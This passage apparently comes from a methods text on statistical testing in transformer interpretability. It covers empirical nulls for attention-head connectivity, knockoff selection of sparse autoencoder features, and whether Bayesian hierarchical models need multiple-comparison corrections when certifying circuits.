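Corrections for multiple testing assume that each p-value is correct, so they don't help if the null hypothesis describes ordinary components poorly. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how well the directions in which one attention head writes to the residual stream line up with the directions that a later head reads. The null hypothesis was that the two sets of directions are randomly oriented relative to each other. Scores from networks with untrained weights fit this hypothesis, with 2% to 3% more than two standard deviations from chance on either side. In trained GPT-2 small, however, 47% of head pairs scored at least two standard deviations above chance.

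Most of those results are probably correct, since training does align heads with one another. But a list of half of all possible connections is no use as a map. Wang therefore estimated an empirical null from the scores themselves. For pairs of the same type and the same distance apart in the network, the standardised score is

z = (score − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5% then selected 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections, of which about 50 might be false. These tests concern the network's weights. In a separate ablation, Wang froze 30 heads that formed a cluster on the map, and this destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated text, against a median of 1.9% for random sets. There were only five random sets,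 so a rank-based p-value could not have been below 0.17, however large the effect.

Pandey found a similar problem with the overlap between heads for different tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 highest-ranked heads for sycophancy were also among the 15 highest for judging false statements, about 12 times as many as chance predicts. But unrelated tasks such as sentiment and topic classification also gave 4 to 7 times the chance level, so a random draw of heads is too weak a baseline. Pandey also shuffled heads only within their own layers, to account for important heads tending to cluster in certain layers. The overlap remained significant in all eight models tested this way.

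Components can also be compared with synthetic copies of themselves. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested which of 512 sparse autoencoder features help predict whether a film review is positive. The method gives each feature a "knockoff", a random copy with the same correlations to the other features but no direct link to the answer. A useless feature is equally likely to score above or below its knockoff, so the number of features that score below by at least some margin estimates how many useless ones score above by at least that margin. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features.

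A feature can miss the cut because its signal is weak, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75% of features are noise or spurious correlations doesn't necessarily follow. The false discovery rate is an average over repeated experiments, so the method doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of these 129 features are false, although the paper suggests researchers could report this. The knockoffs also assume roughly normal data, which is doubtful for features that are usually zero.

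An empirical null works for finding components that stand out, but using it to certify a match would be a serious mistake. If ablating any one of 144 heads lowers the logit difference by about 0.3, the empirical null is centred on a loss of 0.3 and no head stands out, yet none of the ablated networks matches the original at a margin of 0.10 or 0.25. An equivalence test has to measure each difference from zero, regardless of the other heads' effects.

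### Does a Bayesian analysis need a correction?

Some Bayesians argue that testing many circuits does not require a correction. The posterior for one circuit depends on the prior and on that circuit's data, and neither changes when the researcher tests 19 others. If the prior correctly describes how the circuits' true differences vary, then 95% of the circuits with a 0.95 probability of matching do match, even if the researcher looks only at the best ones.

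The argument is sound, but the condition is hard to meet. With a flat prior, accepting every circuit whose probability of a match is above 0.95 has almost the same error rates as TOST. For 20 independent circuits at the margin, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one is still about 64%. A flat prior makes huge differences as plausible as small ones, which is not believable for any collection of circuits.

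A hierarchical model estimates the prior from the circuits themselves. If their true differences have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and each measurement has standard error SE, then the estimate for a circuit with measured difference d is

estimate = (τ² · d + SE² · μ) / (τ² + SE²)

When the circuits vary little, τ is small and the model pulls every measurement strongly towards the mean, but when they vary a lot, the measurements barely change.

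In the example of 20 circuits that all truly lose 0.10 logits, the best one typically appears to lose only 0.057, with a standard error of 0.023. At a margin of 0.10, the probability that it matches depends on the prior:

| Prior | Estimated loss | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.057 | 0.97 |
| Mean loss 0.10, τ = 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.95 |
| Mean loss 0.10, τ = 0.01 | 0.093 | 0.77 |

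Since the true losses are identical, the 20 measurements will differ only by chance, and the model will usually estimate a small τ. The false match then disappears without an explicit correction. But this requires estimating τ from the data. In Wainer's simple introductory model, the researcher instead sets the shared mean and spread in advance. Wainer warns that a narrow choice can affect the results more than the data do, while a very wide one, which is close to a flat prior, hardly constrains them.

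Pulling estimates towards the mean can also create false matches. Suppose most of the circuits are good, with an average loss of 0.02 and a τ of 0.02, and one circuit has a measured loss of 0.12. The model reduces that circuit's estimated loss to 0.063 and gives it a 99% probability of matching at a margin of 0.10, although its measured loss is above the margin. This would be reasonable if the losses followed a normal distribution, in which such an outlier is very unlikely. It is much less reasonable if one circuit lacks an essential component, so the researcher should look at the separate estimates too.

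Even with a good prior, the 0.95 threshold limits the share of false matches but not the chance of having at least one. If 20 circuits each had an independent 0.95 probability of matching, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false match. For a guarantee closer to Holm's, the researcher can accept circuits in order, starting with the most certain, and stop before the sum of their probabilities of not matching exceeds 0.05.
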